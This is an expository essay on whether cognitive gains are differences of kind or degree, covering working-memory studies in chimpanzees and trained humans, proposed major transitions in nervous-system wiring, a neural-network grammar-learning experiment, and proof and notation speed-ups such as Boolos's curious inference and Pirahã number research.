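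Researchers also disagree about the size of a chimpanzee's working memory. *The prefrontal cortex*, a review, puts a chimpanzee's visual span at two items, plus or minus one, about the same as a five-year-old child's, and a human adult's at seven. Seven is the traditional human figure, but chunking and rehearsal can inflate it. Cowan's estimate for humans is four chunks, only about two more than the chimpanzee span. In *Chimpanzees' working memory is remarkably similar to our own*, an article in The Conversation, another team reports that chimpanzees did as well as seven-year-old children on a task that required them to keep updating what they remembered. The team takes this as evidence against a fundamental difference. Human seven-year-olds can use nested sentences, so if the result is right, a small working memory cannot be the whole reason why chimpanzees don't.

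### Ayumu and the numerals

The best-known evidence that chimpanzees have better working memory than humans comes from a young chimpanzee called Ayumu. In 2007 Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa showed him five numerals scattered over a touchscreen, covered them with white squares, and had him touch the squares in numerical order. When the numerals were visible for about two-thirds of a second, Ayumu and a group of university students both got around 80 per cent of trials right. At about a fifth of a second, the students fell to around 40 per cent, while Ayumu stayed at about 80.

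Ayumu had practised the task far more than the students. *Humans 1, Chimps 0*, by Collins, describes two studies that gave people more practice. In 2009 Alan Silberberg and David Kearns found that trained people could match Ayumu, and in 2010 Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson trained two students until they beat him. The samples were very small, but two people are enough to refute the claim that humans can't match him.

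The chimpanzee Ayumu's score does not show that he can hold five items in working memory. He might have seen the numerals as one shape, and so as a single chunk, or read some of them from a brief afterimage of the screen. Cowan excludes tests in which people can refill working memory from such a sensory trace. A single task can therefore make a chimpanzee look superior to humans, and practice on the same task can reverse the ranking.

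### A late mutation

In *Working Memory, its Executive Functions, and the Emergence of Modern Thinking*, Coolidge and Wynn (2005) propose that a genetic mutation between 60,000 and 130,000 years ago altered networks in the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the brain, and produced modern human thinking. They leave open whether the mutation increased general working-memory capacity and the ability to make and carry out plans, or only *phonological storage*, which keeps the sounds of speech in mind for a few seconds.

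If general working memory capacity grew, planning and reasoning should have improved directly. If only the store for speech sounds grew, the gain would have been narrow at first, and other abilities would then have improved because people could use longer and more complicated sentences. It is hard to tell from tools and ornaments which happened, because people with better language would also have made better tools. Tools might also have improved over generations without any change in memory.

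The version based on speech sounds has another problem. In 2007 the psychologist Philip Beaman objected that Coolidge and Wynn had misread the evidence from patients who had lost short-term memory through brain damage. Some of these patients can repeat only two or three digits but still hold a fairly normal conversation. A larger store could still have helped people who were developing language, but these cases make a dramatic effect less likely.

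### Eighty digits and six consonants

In May 1978 William Chase and Anders Ericsson started training a student, known as SF, to remember digits. They read him random digits at one per second and he repeated them in order. The next list was one digit longer if he was right and one digit shorter if he was wrong. SF began with an ordinary span of seven digits. *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (1980) reports that he reached 79 after more than 230 hours of practice, and he later got to 82.

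On the fourth day SF said he had reached his limit, but on the fifth his span suddenly passed ten digits. He was a good long-distance runner and had begun to hear the digits as running times. For example, 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for a mile. Later he used dates and ages for digits that could not be a time, so 893 became a very old man of 89.3. Before he had invented these other categories, Chase and Ericsson (1982), in *Skill and Working Memory*, gave him lists that contained no possible running times, and his span fell by about 20 per cent. It rose by more than 25 per cent on lists made entirely of running times.

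Running times alone could not have taken SF to 80 digits. Even if he could hold seven groups of four digits, he would have stopped at 28. A woman in the same experiments turned digits into dates and times of day, so 9365342 became 3 September 1965 at 3:42 p.m. She never got much beyond 18 digits, or four groups. SF went further by planning how to arrange the groups in advance. He combined three or four groups into a larger group, and later combined those larger groups too, so that each part of the list had a known position in long-term memory.

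His short-term memory capacity did not seem to grow. He never put more than five digits in one running time, date or age, and after some early trouble he never put more than four groups together. When the experimenters made him recite the alphabet for 20 seconds before he answered, he lost only the last few digits of the list. *A Mnemonic System for Digit Span* (Chase and Ericsson, 1979) reports that when they gave him letters instead of digits after three months of practice, his span dropped to about six consonants.

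SF had made a qualitative gain on a very small family of problems. No untrained person can repeat 80 digits after hearing them once at that speed, however hard they try. A second runner learned the method and reached 68 digits, again with no improvement on consonants. Chase and Ericsson concluded that practice does not increase the capacity of short-term memory, which they put at three or four units.

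Expertise in games is just as specific. Go and gomoku use the same board and the same black and white stones, but go players try to surround their opponent's stones, while gomoku players try to get five in a row. In an experiment that Chase and Ericsson describe, Marc Eisenstadt and Yaakov Kareev taught people both games and showed them the same position twice, the second time turned on its side with the colours swapped. When people thought the position came from a game of go, they remembered the stones that mattered in go almost twice as well as those that mattered in gomoku. When they thought it came from gomoku, the advantage was reversed. Which stones they remembered depended on the patterns they expected.

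### What memory training improves

SF practised only digits, so perhaps more varied training would bring broader gains. Many programs train working memory directly. In a typical exercise, a person hears a stream of letters and judges whether each is the same as the one two or three places earlier. The exercise gets harder as the person improves.

In 2016 Monica Melby-Lervåg and colleagues combined 87 studies of such training. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* summarises their results as differences between trained people and a control group that did some other activity, measured in standard deviations:

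| What the researchers tested | Advantage of trained people |
|---|---|
| The training task, or one very like it | About 0.8 |
| Other working-memory tasks | About 0.3 |
| Reasoning, verbal ability, reading and arithmetic | Less than 0.1 |

A later meta-analysis, *Can we enhance working memory* (2024), covered 33 comparisons of fluid intelligence with 2,729 people. The average advantage was 0.007 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval −0.105 to 0.118), or about a tenth of a point on the usual IQ scale. The data are hard to reconcile with an average gain of more than about two points.

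*Examining Working Memory Training for Healthy Adults* (November 2024) combined six earlier meta-analyses of memory exercises, mindfulness, physical activity and video games. It found a small gain in working memory itself, most reliably from the memory exercises.

Newer trials have not changed the picture much. In *Executive Function and Transfer Effect Training in Children*, a 2025 pilot study, training did not improve fluid intelligence. A 2026 trial with older adults, *A comparison of single-domain and multidomain executive functions cognitive training*, was more encouraging. People who trained only working memory got better at remembering regular tasks, such as taking a pill after breakfast. People who also trained other kinds of mental control got better at remembering one-off errands and appointments too. These gains are useful, but they are still improvements in memory.

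More hours of the same exercise would probably not produce broad gains. Participants in the 87 studies typically trained for 10 to 12 hours in total, which may be too short to change fluid intelligence, one of the most stable things psychologists measure. But SF trained for about 20 times as long, and his memory for consonants did not improve. Ni and colleagues even describe *negative transfer*, in which practice on one memory task makes people worse at another. This makes sense if people learn a routine for the trained task and apply it where it does not fit.

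### How the evidence fits together

Working memory can correlate with reasoning even though training it doesn't improve reasoning, because training seems to change how people code information rather than how much they can hold. SF still had three or four places, but he learned to store a running time in each. The new code didn't help him with letters or abstract patterns, so we would not expect his reasoning to improve.

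The correlation could also have nothing to do with the size of the store. Tests of working memory and tests of reasoning both require people to concentrate and ignore distractions, so someone with good control of attention would do well on both. Good health or schooling could also raise both scores. In any of these cases, giving someone room for a fifth item in memory might not improve their reasoning.

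We can't tell from the training studies whether attention or the store is responsible. *Can we enhance working memory* also found no significant relation between the size of a study's gains in memory and the size of its gains in reasoning. But if the gains in memory came from better coding, they would not carry over to reasoning, even if a larger store would. The estimate is also very imprecise. Each standard deviation of improvement in memory went with an improvement of 0.135 standard deviations in fluid intelligence, with a standard error of 0.228, so the true figure could be above 0.5 or below zero.

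### Testing a larger store

No study has enlarged the underlying store, so nobody knows what room for one or two more items would do for an adult human. Testing this would require a way to enlarge the store, perhaps with a drug or brain stimulation, and no known method does this reliably.

The researchers would then have to show that the store itself had grown. A longer digit span would not be enough, as SF demonstrated. They would need to find about the same increase for colours, words and sounds that the participants had never practised, while preventing chunking and rehearsal. They would also need tests of attention that require almost no memory, because if those scores rose too, better concentration might explain any improvement in reasoning.

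To test whether the gain was a difference in kind, researchers should predict in advance which problems would become solvable. On Halford's account, people with two more places in working memory should do better than chance on five-way interactions but improve very little on two-way interactions, which they could already understand. If people instead became slightly more accurate on everything, the gain would look quantitative. A trial would also need about 400 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an improvement of a fifth of a standard deviation.

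Experimenters can already take up part of people's working memory for a few minutes, for example by asking them to keep three digits in mind while they read Halford's charts. If this lowered the limit from four variables to two, it would support the idea that the number of free places in working memory determines which relations people can grasp. Remembering digits also takes attention, so another group should read the same charts while pressing a key whenever they hear a tone, which is distracting but requires remembering almost nothing.

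## Does the brain's wiring matter more than its size?

Neuron counts and working-memory tests measure a brain's size and capacity, but not how its neurons connect. Two brains of the same size could handle very different problems if signals in one could only travel from the senses to the muscles, while signals in the other could also loop back. Some biologists and philosophers think that a few such changes in wiring made new kinds of intelligence possible during evolution, and they call these changes *major transitions*.

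### What counts as a major transition

In 1995, the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry popularized the idea of a major transition. They listed eight in the history of life, including the joining of separate genes into chromosomes, the origin of multicellular organisms, and the change from primate groups to human societies with language (Saberi 2025, *How to Relate Major Transitions in Life and Cognition?*).

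A large, useful change is a major transition only if it also alters what can evolve afterwards. The evolution of chromosomes was one such transition. A cell copies all the genes on a chromosome together, so these genes no longer compete to be copied first. This was useful immediately, and much later it allowed organisms to evolve networks of genes that work together, which separate genes could not have formed.

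The later benefits of a major transition cannot explain why it happened, because natural selection cannot act on benefits that do not yet exist. Anyone who proposes such a transition therefore has to find an advantage it would have given the first animals or cells to make it.

Transitions are also hard to undo. Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, descend from free-living bacteria. Most of their genes have since moved to the cell's nucleus, so mitochondria are unlikely ever to live independently again.

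This is close to the opening test for a gain in kind, but a major transition does not have to give an animal any new ability at first.

### Five ways to wire a nervous system

Barron, Halina and Klein (2023) apply this idea to brains in *Transitions in cognitive evolution*. They find at least five transitions in *control flow*, the way information moves through a nervous system and determines what happens next.

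The first produced *decentralized* nervous systems. Without nerves, signals have to spread through the body as chemicals, which is slow and imprecise in a large animal. Jellyfish, corals and hydras (small freshwater relatives of jellyfish) have a net of nerves that connects sensors with nearby muscles, but no brain. Once an animal has one net, evolution can divide it into several. A hydra has three nets. One makes its body narrower, another pulls it into a ball, and the third stretches it out in response to light. Animals with nerve nets can learn to ignore a harmless stimulus, and sea anemones can learn simple associations.

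Flatworms and roundworms have a *centralized* system, with a brain in the head that collects information from the senses and sends commands to the body. This saves wiring. Linking ten organs directly to one another takes 45 connections, and an eleventh adds ten more. Connecting each organ to a central hub takes only ten, and an eleventh adds one. Information mostly flows one way, from the senses through the brain to the muscles, an arrangement engineers call *feed-forward*. Worms with such brains can combine information from different senses and learn that a signal matters only in a certain context.

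In the *recurrent* brains of insects, later stages of processing also send signals back to earlier ones. A signal can keep circulating after its cause has gone, which gives the insect a short working memory and lets it learn how events at different times are related. The brain can also use a copy of its own commands to cancel out the effects of the insect's movements on what it sees. The immediate advantage was probably that a recurrent brain needs fewer neurons. To process something five times, a feed-forward brain needs five layers of neurons, while a recurrent brain can reuse one layer.

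Vertebrates and cephalopods, the group that includes octopuses, have a *laminated* system, in which several recurrent systems work in parallel and affect one another. This arrangement doesn't require physical layers, since birds have it in clusters of neurons. When a mammal acts, one set of loops helps it choose a goal and another refines the movement. With practice, some control passes from the cortex to the cerebellum. Having several pathways for the same job also helps evolution, because one pathway can take on a new function while the others continue with the old one.

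The last transition produced a *reflective* system, which can represent its own control flow and change it. A cook who decides to chop everything before turning on the stove changes the order of the steps without learning a new one. This ability lets people improve their methods as well as their answers. It also suits language, because one person can give another a whole procedure as instructions. Barron and colleagues give only the human brain as an example.

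They do not rank these systems from worst to best. A roundworm can survive damage that would cripple a more complex animal. Recurrent networks need more training before they are useful. Honeybees learn their way around after a few short flights, and more flexibility would be of little use to an animal with such a short life.

The account explains the difference between a jellyfish and a bee much better than the difference between an elephant and a lemur. All mammals have laminated brains, so the first four transitions cannot explain why some mammals are more intelligent than others. Differences in the number of neurons could still matter a great deal among animals with the same basic wiring.

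### Wiring first or learning first

Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka also propose five major transitions, but define them by how animals learn. Their third and best-known transition is to *unlimited associative learning*. An animal with only limited associative learning can link a simple stimulus with a response, such as a smell with moving towards food. It cannot do this for a combination of stimuli from different senses, or when there is a delay between the stimulus and what follows. An animal with unlimited associative learning can do both. It might learn that a blue flower with a certain smell contains nectar, even if neither the colour nor the smell is a reliable sign alone, and then use this knowledge when it learns something else.

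Ginsburg and Jablonka think this ability arose in arthropods (the group that includes insects) and vertebrates around the time of the Cambrian explosion, more than 500 million years ago, when many new kinds of animal appeared. They also take it as a sign of basic consciousness. In their account, the next transition is to animals with imagination, and the last is to humans who use symbols and learn from their culture.

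Saberi says that the two lists roughly match. Both begin with nerve nets, continue with central nervous systems and end with humans. They match less well in the middle, since unlimited associative learning includes both insects and vertebrates, while Barron and colleagues put a transition between the two groups.

The two accounts also disagree about causes. Ginsburg and Jablonka think animals that learned better had an advantage, and that changes in the nervous system followed. According to Barron and colleagues, more economical wiring came first and made new kinds of learning possible later. They warn against explaining a change by abilities that appeared only in distant descendants. Saberi replies that early animals may already have had primitive versions of these abilities, in which case better learning would have helped them immediately. This is an empirical question, and the answer could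 differ for each transition.

### Nervous systems as automata

The terms "recurrent" and "laminated" describe how a brain is arranged, but not which problems it can solve. Klein and Barron (2024), in *Comparing cognition across major transitions using the hierarchy of formal automata*, propose to connect the two by placing nervous systems on the hierarchy of automata, which runs from the finite automaton to the Turing machine. They link each kind of wiring to a level using research on which artificial neural networks match which automata.

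If this classification worked, biologists could state exactly what each transition added. But every brain has limited memory, so strictly speaking it is a finite automaton, like a laptop. Klein and Barron therefore refer to a system's *effective* architecture, and the classification depends on when a memory limit can be ignored.

The transitions do not correspond exactly to the levels either. *Sequential Structure All the Way Down*, a newsletter post by a developer of tests for sequence learning, summarises Klein and Barron's scheme and says that the change from a nerve net to a central brain leaves a nervous system in the same formal class. The change makes coordination faster, which would be a quantitative gain by the possibility test, even though it allowed more complicated bodies to evolve.

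Most animal behaviour may also fall within the lowest level, where the usual hierarchy makes no distinctions. *Aural pattern recognition experiments and the subregular hierarchy* (2011) recommends dividing this level into smaller steps, because these are more likely to reveal differences between human and animal minds. Some steps require a machine to notice only which sounds occur next to each other, while others require it to count up to a fixed number.

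However, counting does not require a brain. A Venus flytrap closes after an insect touches its trigger hairs twice in quick succession. *How (not) to Talk to a Plant* finds that a model of this behaviour must be able to count up to a threshold, and places the flytrap's behaviour on a different level from that of related plants such as sundews. We therefore can't tell whether a system thinks from its place on the hierarchy, which describes a pattern of behaviour.

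Behaviour can also be a poor guide to the limits of a brain. A preliminary analysis of animal behaviour sequences in the newsletter post found that mouse grooming was less complex than finch calls. But a mouse may be able to learn much more complicated sequences than grooming requires.

One proposal for how a brain might reach a higher level depends on both wiring and size. Rodriguez and Granger suggested in 2016 that the hippocampus, a structure important for memory, works like a stack. Bursts of activity there replay recent events forwards or backwards, and a backward replay retrieves the latest item first, as a stack does. On this theory, a species can handle more complex sequences if its cortex is larger relative to its hippocampus, and humans crossed a threshold when this ratio rose far enough. But human sentences are nested so shallowly that a finite automaton could also handle them,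 so evidence that people have a stack would have to come from studying how the brain works.

### Comparing different wirings at the same size

Researchers can't rewire a worm's brain to see what it could then learn, but they can do this with artificial neural networks. In *Exploring Major Transitions in the Evolution of Biological Cognition* (2025), Voudouris, Barron and colleagues built 800 such networks to test three of the five proposed architectures. The team included all three researchers who proposed the theory.

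They compared three kinds of network. The feed-forward networks received a whole string of letters at once and passed the information in one direction. The plain recurrent networks moved along the string and combined the input at each step with the results of earlier steps. The gated recurrent networks did the same, but also had gates that controlled how much earlier information to keep. The team built two versions of each kind, one with ordinary layers and one with laminated layers, in which information went through two separate channels that joined only at the end.

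Each network had to learn an artificial grammar, a set of rules for which strings are correct. For each grammar, the team generated 500 correct and 500 incorrect strings of twelve letters. They trained the networks on most of the strings and tested them on the rest.

The grammars fell into seven classes. The simplest restricted which letters or short groups of letters could appear next to each other. A harder class required counting repeats. If the number of repeats had to be even, *abcabcabcabc* was correct because it has four, while *abcdabcdabcd* was wrong because it has three. In the two hardest classes, letters far apart had to match. For example, the second half of a string might have to mirror the first.

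To separate the effect of wiring from that of size, the team built every kind of network in the same 16 sizes, from 32 to 512 neurons, and with one to three layers. They then used a statistical model to estimate how each kind would score if size and number of layers were equal. The table gives the percentage of test strings that the networks classified correctly, for four of the seven classes:

| Type of rule | Feed-forward | Plain recurrent | Gated recurrent |
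|---|---|---|---|
| Which short groups of letters may appear | 96.5 | 95.5 | 97.8 |
| How many times a group repeats | 86.8 | 87.1 | 89.6 |
| Links between the two halves | 92.5 | 91.6 | 95.5 |
| Links between the three thirds | 92.8 | 93.2 | 96.5 |

Gated networks did best on every class of rules. They beat feed-forward networks by 1.3 percentage points on the simplest rules and by 3.7 on the hardest, where they made about half as many mistakes. Voudouris and colleagues describe this as a qualitative improvement with the features of a major transition. Recurrent networks can also read a string in pieces, which feed-forward networks cannot. They are harder to train, much as a major transition is hard for evolution to make.

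"Qualitative" is too strong a word for these scores, because the feed-forward networks classified nearly 93 per cent of the hardest strings correctly. They could do this because every string had twelve letters, and a finite automaton can handle any rule when the strings have a fixed length. The experiment therefore could not show that any task was beyond a feed-forward network.

The recurrent networks may not have used much memory either. They received the string through a sliding window, and the team varied its width from one letter to twelve. In the grammars that linked two halves, the first letter was often linked to the seventh, the second to the eighth, and so on. The networks did best on this class with a window of seven letters, which includes both letters of a pair at once. When the first letter was linked to the fifth, they did best with a window of five. Voudouris and colleagues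 acknowledge that relying on the window in this way is a valid shortcut for strings of fixed length. A better test would train networks on strings of twelve letters and then give them strings of fifty.

Plain recurrent networks, which have feedback but no gates, did slightly worse than feed-forward ones on most classes. The gains came when gates also controlled what the network remembered. Because gates add connections, a gated layer has about three times as many as a plain recurrent layer with the same number of neurons. The paper describes the networks' sizes as numbers of neurons in one place and as numbers of connections in another. If they were numbers of neurons, the gated networks had more connections than the other networks, which may explain some of their lead.

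Lamination lowered scores by about half a percentage point on the hardest rules, and it helped only the feed-forward networks, by less than a tenth of a point. This is weak evidence that lamination doesn't help animals, because parallel systems in a vertebrate's brain constantly influence each other, while the artificial channels could not interact until the end. Voudouris and colleagues suggest that lamination may need some way to coordinate the channels, or may help only with other tasks, such as learning a song.

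The experiment supports the claim that networks of the same size can learn the same task better or worse depending on their wiring. It does not show whether changing the wiring matters more than, say, a tenfold increase in size.

### Lists drawn up with hindsight

Critics have complained that Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's original list of major evolutionary transitions is arbitrary, because they used two criteria that do not always go together. One was that things that once reproduced independently became parts of a larger individual, as single cells did in multicellular organisms. The other was a new way of storing or passing on information, which is the only criterion human language meets.

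Saberi would keep only the first criterion for transitions in life, which would remove language from that list. Transitions in cognition would then be a separate category, because new wiring in a brain does not join several animals into one. For each category, Saberi asks for a single definition that fits every item and an explanation more specific than "natural selection favoured the change". Saberi thinks the lists of Barron and colleagues and of Ginsburg and Jablonka both meet this standard. *Early transitions in the evolution of cognition* (2025) argues instead for a broader framework that covers living structures at every level, whether or not a new kind of individual appears.

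If Saberi is right, the fact that cells joined to form animals and animals formed colonies gives little reason to expect another transition in intelligence, because these events belong to a different category.

A deeper problem is that we recognise a transition by what came after it. Barron and colleagues warn that people tend to choose changes that seem important to humans, so they look at wiring instead of abilities such as language. But we know that recurrent wiring opened new possibilities only because insects and other animals later used them. If it had appeared in one species of worm that soon died out, nobody would call it a major transition.

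Lamination is less open to this objection, because vertebrates and cephalopods acquired it separately and both groups became flexible learners. But they also had other traits in common. *A multi trait embodied framework for the evolution of brains and cognition* attributes such transitions to combinations of traits. Among the most important were sharp eyes and laminated visual regions, which increased both the demands on the brain and its computing power by several orders of magnitude. If wiring, senses and computing power all changed together, we can't determine how much each contributed by comparing living animals.

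### Humans and other apes

The human transition is the hardest to assess because there is only one example of it. Barron and colleagues do not say whether chimpanzees have reflective brains. Their description implies that humans have made a transition that other apes have not, but they do not specify where the boundary lies.

Biologists can look for the earlier transitions in a map of the nervous system, as researchers have done for the fruit fly. This still takes some judgement, since roundworms have a few feedback connections but count as feed-forward. But Barron and colleagues describe reflection mostly by what the brain can do. They associate it with structures in the cerebral hemispheres, especially the frontal lobes, which other apes also have. Until someone identifies a connection or circuit that humans have and chimpanzees lack, reflection is closer to a new ability than to a new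 kind of wiring, and Barron and colleagues' definition of a transition excludes new abilities.

They also take no position on whether reflection requires language or the other way around. If people become reflective by learning a language, the important change could be partly cultural. A child who grew up without language would then have the same wiring at birth as other children but might never become fully able to reflect.

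Apes may have some of this ability. In the reversal tests, they learned a general rule for switching, which looks like a simple form of learning how to learn. This does not prove that apes can represent their own control flow, because an animal could acquire the habit of switching without representing anything about itself. A better test would be whether an ape can rearrange the steps of a familiar task when the old order stops working, without much trial and error.

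Reflection also cannot be the whole difference between humans and apes. Barron and colleagues take the term from computer science, where it means that a program can read and change its own code. Ordinary computers have been able to do this for decades without becoming intelligent, although programmers rarely use the ability.

The theory doesn't imply that humans made the final transition. Barron and colleagues say there have been "at least five" and describe a branching tree with no top. They suggest that changes in wiring usually spread because they save resources, and there is no obvious reason why this should have stopped. Macquarie University's *Five steps to a world of intelligent life* (2023), a press release about their work, says there is a long way to go before AI can join the list, which at least treats that as possible.

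The list of major transitions may not end when a brain effectively reaches the level of a Turing machine, the highest level in the usual hierarchy of automata. If centralization was a major transition without any change of formal class, others could follow in the same way. The theory gives no method for predicting them, because the first five come from comparing existing animals.

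## Can notation, abstraction and outside memory produce a jump in the same brain?

Brains take many thousands of years to evolve new wiring, but a person can learn a new way of writing numbers in a few weeks. If that person can then solve problems they couldn't solve before, the notation must be responsible, because the brain has barely changed.

### Tally marks and digits

The simplest way to record a number is to make one mark for each thing counted. At one mark a second, recording a million this way would take eleven and a half days, and recording a trillion would take nearly 32,000 years. Decimal notation needs only seven digits for a million and thirteen for a trillion.

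A tally of *n* things has *n* marks because each mark adds only one. In *positional notation*, a digit's value depends on its place, so each extra place multiplies the number of values that can be written by ten. A person can write 10ᵏ different numbers with *k* places, so a number *n* needs only about log₁₀ *n* digits.

Positional notation lets people calculate directly with digits. Short numerals would be much less useful if people had to turn them back into tally marks first. To multiply 4,825 by 3,967, a schoolchild multiplies each digit of one number by each digit of the other and adds up the results. This takes sixteen small products from the multiplication table. In tally marks, writing the answer alone would take about 19 million strokes. Multiplying two eight-digit numbers takes 64 small products with digits, but the answer in tally marks would take at least a hundred trillion strokes.

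Some problems stay hard in any notation. Finding a number's factors by trying every divisor up to its square root still takes ten times as many trials when the number has two more digits. Older calculating aids were also better than the written numerals of their time suggest. Romans could multiply large numbers with counters on a board whose columns worked by place value, even though their written numerals did not. *Numbers in a Nutshell*, a book on the archaeology of numbers, attributes the growth of arithmetic to a series of material devices, including fingers, tallies, tokens and written symbols.

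Deutsch used place value as an example of a jump to universality, because Roman numerals run out of symbols for large numbers and place-value digits don't. But tally marks can also represent any whole number, so the advantage of digits over tallies must be that they take less effort to write and use, rather than that they are universal.

People mostly needed new rules to get from whole numbers to fractions and the square root of −1. The pair (1, 2) can stand for one half once somebody decides that (2, 4) means the same thing and works out how to add such pairs. Complex numbers, which include the square root of −1, are pairs too, with a different rule for multiplication. Indian mathematicians were using place value with a zero by the seventh century, but nobody calculated with square roots of negative numbers until the sixteenth. Having digits that could encode the new numbers was not enough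 to give anyone the idea. No notation can name everything, either, because a line has more points than there are finite strings of symbols.

### A proof too long for the universe

Abstraction can save even more than place value does. The best-known example comes from the logician George Boolos's 1987 paper "A Curious Inference", which compares two kinds of logic. *First-order logic* allows statements about all the objects under discussion, such as "every number has a successor". *Second-order logic* also allows statements about all the properties or sets of those objects.

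Boolos's argument has five premises. Read as statements about whole numbers, the first three define a function *f*:

- *f*(*n*, 1) = 2, for every *n*
- *f*(1, *x* + 1) = *f*(1, *x*) + 2
- *f*(*n* + 1, *x* + 1) = *f*(*n*, *f*(*n* + 1, *x*))

The other two are that the number 1 has some property D, and that whenever a number has D, so does the next number. The conclusion is that *f*(5, 5) has D.

This is obviously true, since every whole number must have D. But *f* grows extremely fast, because each row of the function repeats the operation of the row before:

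| *n* | What *f*(*n*, *x*) does | Values for *x* = 1, 2, 3, 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Doubles *x* | 2, 4, 6, 8 |
| 2 | Raises 2 to the power *x* | 2, 4, 8, 16 |
| 3 | Builds a stack of *x* twos, each the exponent of the one below | 2, 4, 16, 65,536 |
| 4 | Repeats the stacking | 2, 4, 65,536, a stack of 65,536 twos |

A stack of only five twos is a number with 19,729 digits. The number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80.

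The straightforward first-order proof shows that 1 has D, so 2 has D, so 3 has D, and so on up to *f*(5, 5). *Some more curious inferences* (Ketland, 2005) reports Boolos's estimate that any first-order proof in a standard system would need at least *f*(4, 4) symbols. That number is the stack of 65,536 twos in the table, so nobody could write such a proof down.

The second-order proof goes roughly as follows:

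1. Call a set *inductive* if it contains 1 and also contains the successor of everything in it. Let N be the collection of things that belong to every inductive set.
2. The number 2 is in N, so every row of *f* starts in N.
3. Row 1 stays in N, because each step only adds 2.
4. If row *n* stays in N, so does row *n* + 1, because each of its values comes from applying row *n* to something already in N.
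5. Using step 4 four times shows that row 5 stays in N, so *f*(5, 5) is in N. The last two premises say that the things with property D form an inductive set. Everything in N therefore has D, including *f*(5, 5).

This proof never calculates *f*(5, 5). It depends on the definition of N, which mentions every inductive set and so is not available in first-order logic. Ketland says that the whole proof fills less than a page even without abbreviations. *Boolos Curious Inference*, a version for the proof assistant Isabelle, divides it into fourteen short steps that the program quickly verified. (A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof.)

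The two logics do not differ here by the possibility test, since the first-order proof exists and someone with unlimited time and paper could write it. But that proof is too long to write within the limits of the physical universe. The second-order proof is so much shorter that it lets people prove in practice what they could not prove in first-order logic.

### What lemmas save

A *lemma* is a result that someone proves once and then reuses. Suppose we know that whenever *x* has D, so does *x* + 1. Using this rule twice proves the lemma that whenever *x* has D, so does *x* + 2. Using that lemma twice proves a second one, about *x* + 4. The twentieth lemma reaches *x* + 1,048,576, although proving each lemma takes only two uses of the previous result. Without lemmas, the same jump takes over a million uses of the original rule.

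In the 1930s Gerhard Gentzen proved that any first-order proof can be rewritten without lemmas. Logicians call a lemma used in a proof a *cut*. Removing the lemmas can lengthen a proof much more than in this example. In the worst case, the length of the new proof is given by a stack of exponents whose height grows with the length of the original.

Even this saving is too small for Boolos's inference. A first-order proof with lemmas would still need far more than *f*(4, 4) symbols, because a stack about as high as the number of symbols in the proof would have to reach *f*(5, 5). *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026) explains that the lemma one would want has to be about properties, and first-order logic cannot state such a lemma.

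Kurt Gödel had found the general phenomenon in 1936. His *speed-up theorem* concerns a series of systems for arithmetic. The first has statements only about numbers, the second adds statements about sets of numbers, the third adds statements about sets of those sets, and so on. For any computable function *g*, however fast it grows, there are infinitely many theorems whose shortest proof in one system is longer than *g*(*l*), where *l* is the length of their shortest proof in the next system up. If *g*(*l*) is 2^*l* and the shortest proof of such a theorem takes 1,000 steps in the higher system, its shortest proof in the lower system takes more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

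The statement "this statement has no proof in arithmetic shorter than a googolplex symbols" shows how this can happen. A googolplex is 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros. If the statement had such a proof, arithmetic would have proved something false. So if arithmetic is sound, the statement is true. Arithmetic can prove it by going through every shorter string of symbols and confirming that none is a proof, which takes at least a googolplex symbols. A stronger system that can prove arithmetic is consistent can use the short argument above instead.

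Gödel also pointed out that the higher system proves some statements that the lower one can't prove at any length. Unlike Boolos's inference, this is also a gain by the possibility test, but the statements logicians use to demonstrate it tend to be as artificial as the problems in the space hierarchy theorem.

Ketland gives more ordinary examples. If 100 people each live in one of 99 houses, at least two of them share a house. Nearly everyone finds this obvious, because they compare the two numbers. In first-order logic without numbers, the claim has to be written out as "there is a person, and another person who is not the first, and another who is neither", and so on. Ketland thinks the proof would probably take more than 100 million symbols. He estimates that even the sentence "there are at least one million books in Cambridge University Library" would be about 10 kilometres long in this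 form.

Boolos argued that because people see at once that his inference is valid, no standard first-order system can be a good model of how they recognise valid arguments. His argument is convincing but limited. Human brains can evidently use an abstraction such as "every whole number" without any change in their wiring, but his example does not show how they acquired it.

Computer experiments help to separate having an abstraction from inventing one. In *Who Finds the Short Proof?* (2022), Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues gave Boolos's problem to programs that search for proofs in higher-order logic, which includes second-order logic. The programs failed on their own, but when the researchers added two definitions, one for an inductive set and one for "*f*(*x*, *y*) belongs to every inductive set", several of them found short proofs, along with the lemmas that Boolos had supplied by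 hand. With a single combined definition, one program, E, needed only a few milliseconds.

The programs' hardware and search methods did not change, so two lines of notation made the difference between failure and success, but people had to supply those lines. Benzmüller and colleagues expected full automation soon, while *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* still describes such programs' ability to introduce their own lemmas as far too weak in general.

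### Number words and exact memory

These examples show how large a gain from notation can be. To find out how many kinds of task it helps with, psychologists have studied people who lack a notation that most others have.

The Pirahã, a people of the Brazilian Amazon, have no words for exact numbers. For *Number as a cognitive technology* (2008), Frank, Everett and colleagues put out spools of thread one at a time and asked speakers how many there were. Everyone used the word *hói* for a single spool. But when the researchers began with ten spools and took them away, some speakers used *hói* for as many as six. The word seems to mean something like "few", so the language appears to have no word even for "one".

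The researchers then asked 14 adults to lay out as many balloons as there were spools. Nine of them also did the last of the five tasks:

| How the researchers presented the spools | Correct trials |
|---|---|
| In an evenly spaced line beside the balloons | 54 of 56 |
| In the same line, but in irregular groups | 50 of 56 |
| In a line pointing away from the participant | 24 of 56 |
| In a line that the researchers then covered | 24 of 56 |
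| Dropped one by one into a cup | 12 of 36 |

The participants were nearly perfect when they could put each balloon next to a spool. That task only requires knowing that each spool gets one balloon and that one extra would be wrong. They did much worse when they had to keep track of the quantity across time or space, and their errors grew with the number of spools. Frank and colleagues conclude that people can have the idea of exact quantity without number words. They describe the words as a technology for remembering exact quantities, because a single word such as "nine" replaces nine separate objects.

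In *Language as a Cognitive Technology*, Frank, Fedorenko and Gibson (2008) found that Americans performed much like the Pirahã on these tasks when the researchers kept them from counting. This is strong evidence that number words matter, since the Americans' brains and schooling had not changed.

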